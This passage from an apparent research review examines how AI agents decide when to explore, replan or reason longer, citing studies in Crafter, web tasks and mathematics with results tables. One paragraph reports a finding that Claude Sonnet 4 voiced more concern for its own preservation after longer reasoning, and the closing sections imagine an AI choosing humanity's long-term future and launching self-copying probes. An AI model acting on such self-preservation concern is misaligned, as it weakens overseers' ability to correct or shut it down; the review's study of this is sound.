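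One likely cause is that agents learn from records of expert performance, which tend to leave out the wrong turns and searches that came before success. *Clearing the Fog* (2026) finds that exploratory actions made up only 0.10 per cent of one set of such records. Further training by trial and error (reinforcement learning) did not restore exploration, because the agents rarely explored and so had few chances to discover that it helped. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) proposes a small planning phase as a remedy. The agent explores its environment before it has a task, summarizes what it has learned, and only then starts work.

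Stronger models sometimes gather information before they act. In a simulated world in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026), the leading models scanned and measured their surroundings before moving. Qwen3, a weaker model, used much of its energy on early interactions and measured very little.

The same model can apparently think too much on one kind of problem and too little on another, though the evidence is weak. In *Don't Overthink, Don't Underthink*, Mia and Amini (2026) used GPT-4.1 to judge the reasoning of a small model, Phi-4-reasoning. GPT-4.1 judged the reasoning excessive on 89 per cent of 500 mathematics problems and insufficient on 62 per cent of 165 general assistant tasks. But they cut off every answer at 4,096 tokens, and Phi-4-reasoning hit that limit on all but one of the assistant tasks, so the limit may account for many of the "insufficient"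 verdicts.

### Learning when to plan

An agent also has to choose when to make a new plan. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, studied this in Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers resources and makes tools. Their theory says that an agent should replan when the expected improvement exceeds

$$C_{plan} = C_{tokens} + C_{latency} + C_{noise}.$$

These terms cover the computation, the delay, and the instability that comes from changing plans too often.

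The researchers first told a large Llama model never to plan, to plan at fixed intervals, or to plan before every action, and ran each version 100 times. Asking it to plan "only when necessary" didn't work, because it tended to plan either always or never. They then trained a much smaller Llama model to decide when to plan, first by having it imitate 1,024 games in which a larger model had planned at varying intervals, and then with reinforcement learning.

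| Model and training | When it plans | Score | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, no extra training | Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| Large, no extra training | Every 4 steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| Large, no extra training | Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |
| Small, practice only | When it chooses | 0.210 | 10,819 |
| Small, examples and practice | Never | 0.298 | 878 |
| Small, examples and practice | When it chooses | 0.387 | 1,714 |

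Planning at every step did little better than never planning. In a second test, where an agent searches a network for a target, the version that always planned backtracked most often. These games pause while the agent thinks, so constant planning can do harm even when it causes no delay.

The small model beat the best version of the large one with 85 per cent fewer tokens, but it needed both stages of training. When trained by practice alone, it did worse with planning than a version that practised without planning, which scored 0.274. Even after both stages, its timing was far from perfect. Another AI model judged that it completed 20 per cent of its plans within 15 steps and had a good reason for replacing another 41 per cent, which leaves 39 per cent that it neither finished nor dropped for a good reason.

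In *PACE* (2026), an agent learns whether to take one, two, four or eight actions before looking and planning again. Its success rate was 15.6 percentage points higher than with the best fixed interval on a sliding puzzle, and 13.1 points higher on a set of simulated science tasks. It also planned less often.

Commercial models can also adjust how much they think, to some extent. In *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a Gemini agent that set its own thinking budget succeeded on 32.1 per cent of web tasks, compared with 32.5 per cent under the best fixed budget and 24.3 per cent under the smallest. *TuringSpace* (2026) suggests that stronger models concentrate their thinking on hard tasks, while weaker ones think almost as long about easy tasks as about hard ones.

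Good timing also requires an agent to use what it has already worked out. The agents in *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) searched exhaustively even when their own map showed the next step. More reasoning helped them finish tasks and sometimes reduced the tokens they used per solved task. In one version of the test, Claude Sonnet 5 used 13,274 tokens per solved task at low effort and 9,741 at medium. The model still didn't appear to find the shorter route.

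### Rewarding thought that pays

Another line of work trains models on the value of computation, the benefit of a step of thought minus its cost. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, turned it into a reward. For a question $x$ with right answer $y$, a chain of reasoning $z$ earns

$$R = \log \pi(y \mid z,x) - \log \pi(y \mid x) - \gamma\,l(z).$$

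The first two terms measure how much the reasoning raises the probability $\pi$ that the model gives the right answer. The last term is a penalty of $\gamma$ for each of the $l(z)$ tokens. If the model already has a 90 per cent chance of giving the right answer, reasoning can raise that chance very little, so a long chain lowers the reward.

De Sabbata and colleagues had two Llama models write four chains of reasoning for each question, kept the chains with above-average rewards, and trained the models on them. After five rounds, the larger model answered 63.5 per cent of questions correctly, using 146 tokens of reasoning on average. An earlier method that rewarded only right answers reached 61.9 per cent with 215 tokens. The models saved more tokens on easy questions than on hard ones, so they had learned more than to be brief.

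In a long task, however, the benefit of thinking at one step may appear only much later. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PORA*, describe several successors that try to account for this, including one that learns a budget for each turn from the result of the whole task. Their own method measures the effect of a single step directly. During training, they save the exact state of a task at that step and run the task to the end twice from there, once with a short thinking allowance for the step and once with a long one. A small program learns from the differences between the runs to predict when long reasoning is worthwhile, and it also factors in how much of the budget later steps will need.

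| Task | Always short | Always long | Learned choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, searchable store (155 questions) | 71.0% | 74.8% | 81.3% |
| Memory, running summary (155 questions) | 79.4% | 83.9% | 81.3% |
| Programming (126 problems) | 68.3% | 73.0% | 73.8% |
| Customer service (40 conversations) | 70.0% | 70.0% | 72.5% |
| Mathematics (500 problems) | 91.8% | 95.0% | 95.4% |

The learned choice clearly improved results on only one of these tasks, and always thinking for longer worked better on another. In programming, the learned choice solved just one more problem than always using the long allowance, but used half as many tokens. So training has done more to reduce wasted thought than to improve the final result. Yan and colleagues also had to fit a separate program for each kind of task, some from two dozen comparisons or fewer.

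### From repeated tasks to a single launch

All of these training methods need an outside measure of success. De Sabbata and colleagues need the right answer to calculate their reward, and Paglieri and colleagues need the game's score. An AI choosing the long-term future, including what to fill galaxies with, would have no such measure of whether it had chosen correctly.

Mistakes in these experiments do little lasting damage. Cuadron and colleagues raised o1's success rate from 21.0 to 27.3 per cent by running it twice at low effort and keeping the attempt with less overthinking, which works only if someone can discard the other attempt. Yan and colleagues also need to return to the same moment and try again, which nobody can do with an irreversible launch.

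Repeated tests can show how an agent performs on average, but not whether it will get one decision right. Even if an agent completed 210 tasks without ever acting too soon, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1.4 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. That rate would be tolerable in data analysis but enormous for an AI choosing whether to wait when a year of delay loses one part in a billion. The estimate would also apply only if the launch resembled the tasks, most of which are far shorter than a planning phase of decades or centuries.

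Long reasoning may also affect a system's goals, which a test with a fixed answer can't measure. Gema and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more concern for its own preservation when it reasoned for longer. The model was only answering written questions, so this is weak evidence of how it would act. But it gives developers a reason to check what a system appears to want after both long and short reasoning.

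The results show that an AI can be skilled at a task and still judge poorly when to stop planning, since agents that could run real experiments committed to poor ideas. They don't show whether this will remain true. Stronger models seem to direct their thinking better, and a far more powerful system might continue that trend. But it might also carry over habits from tasks where a quick attempt does no harm and someone soon reports whether it worked, and those habits would serve it badly when it launched its first self-copying probe.
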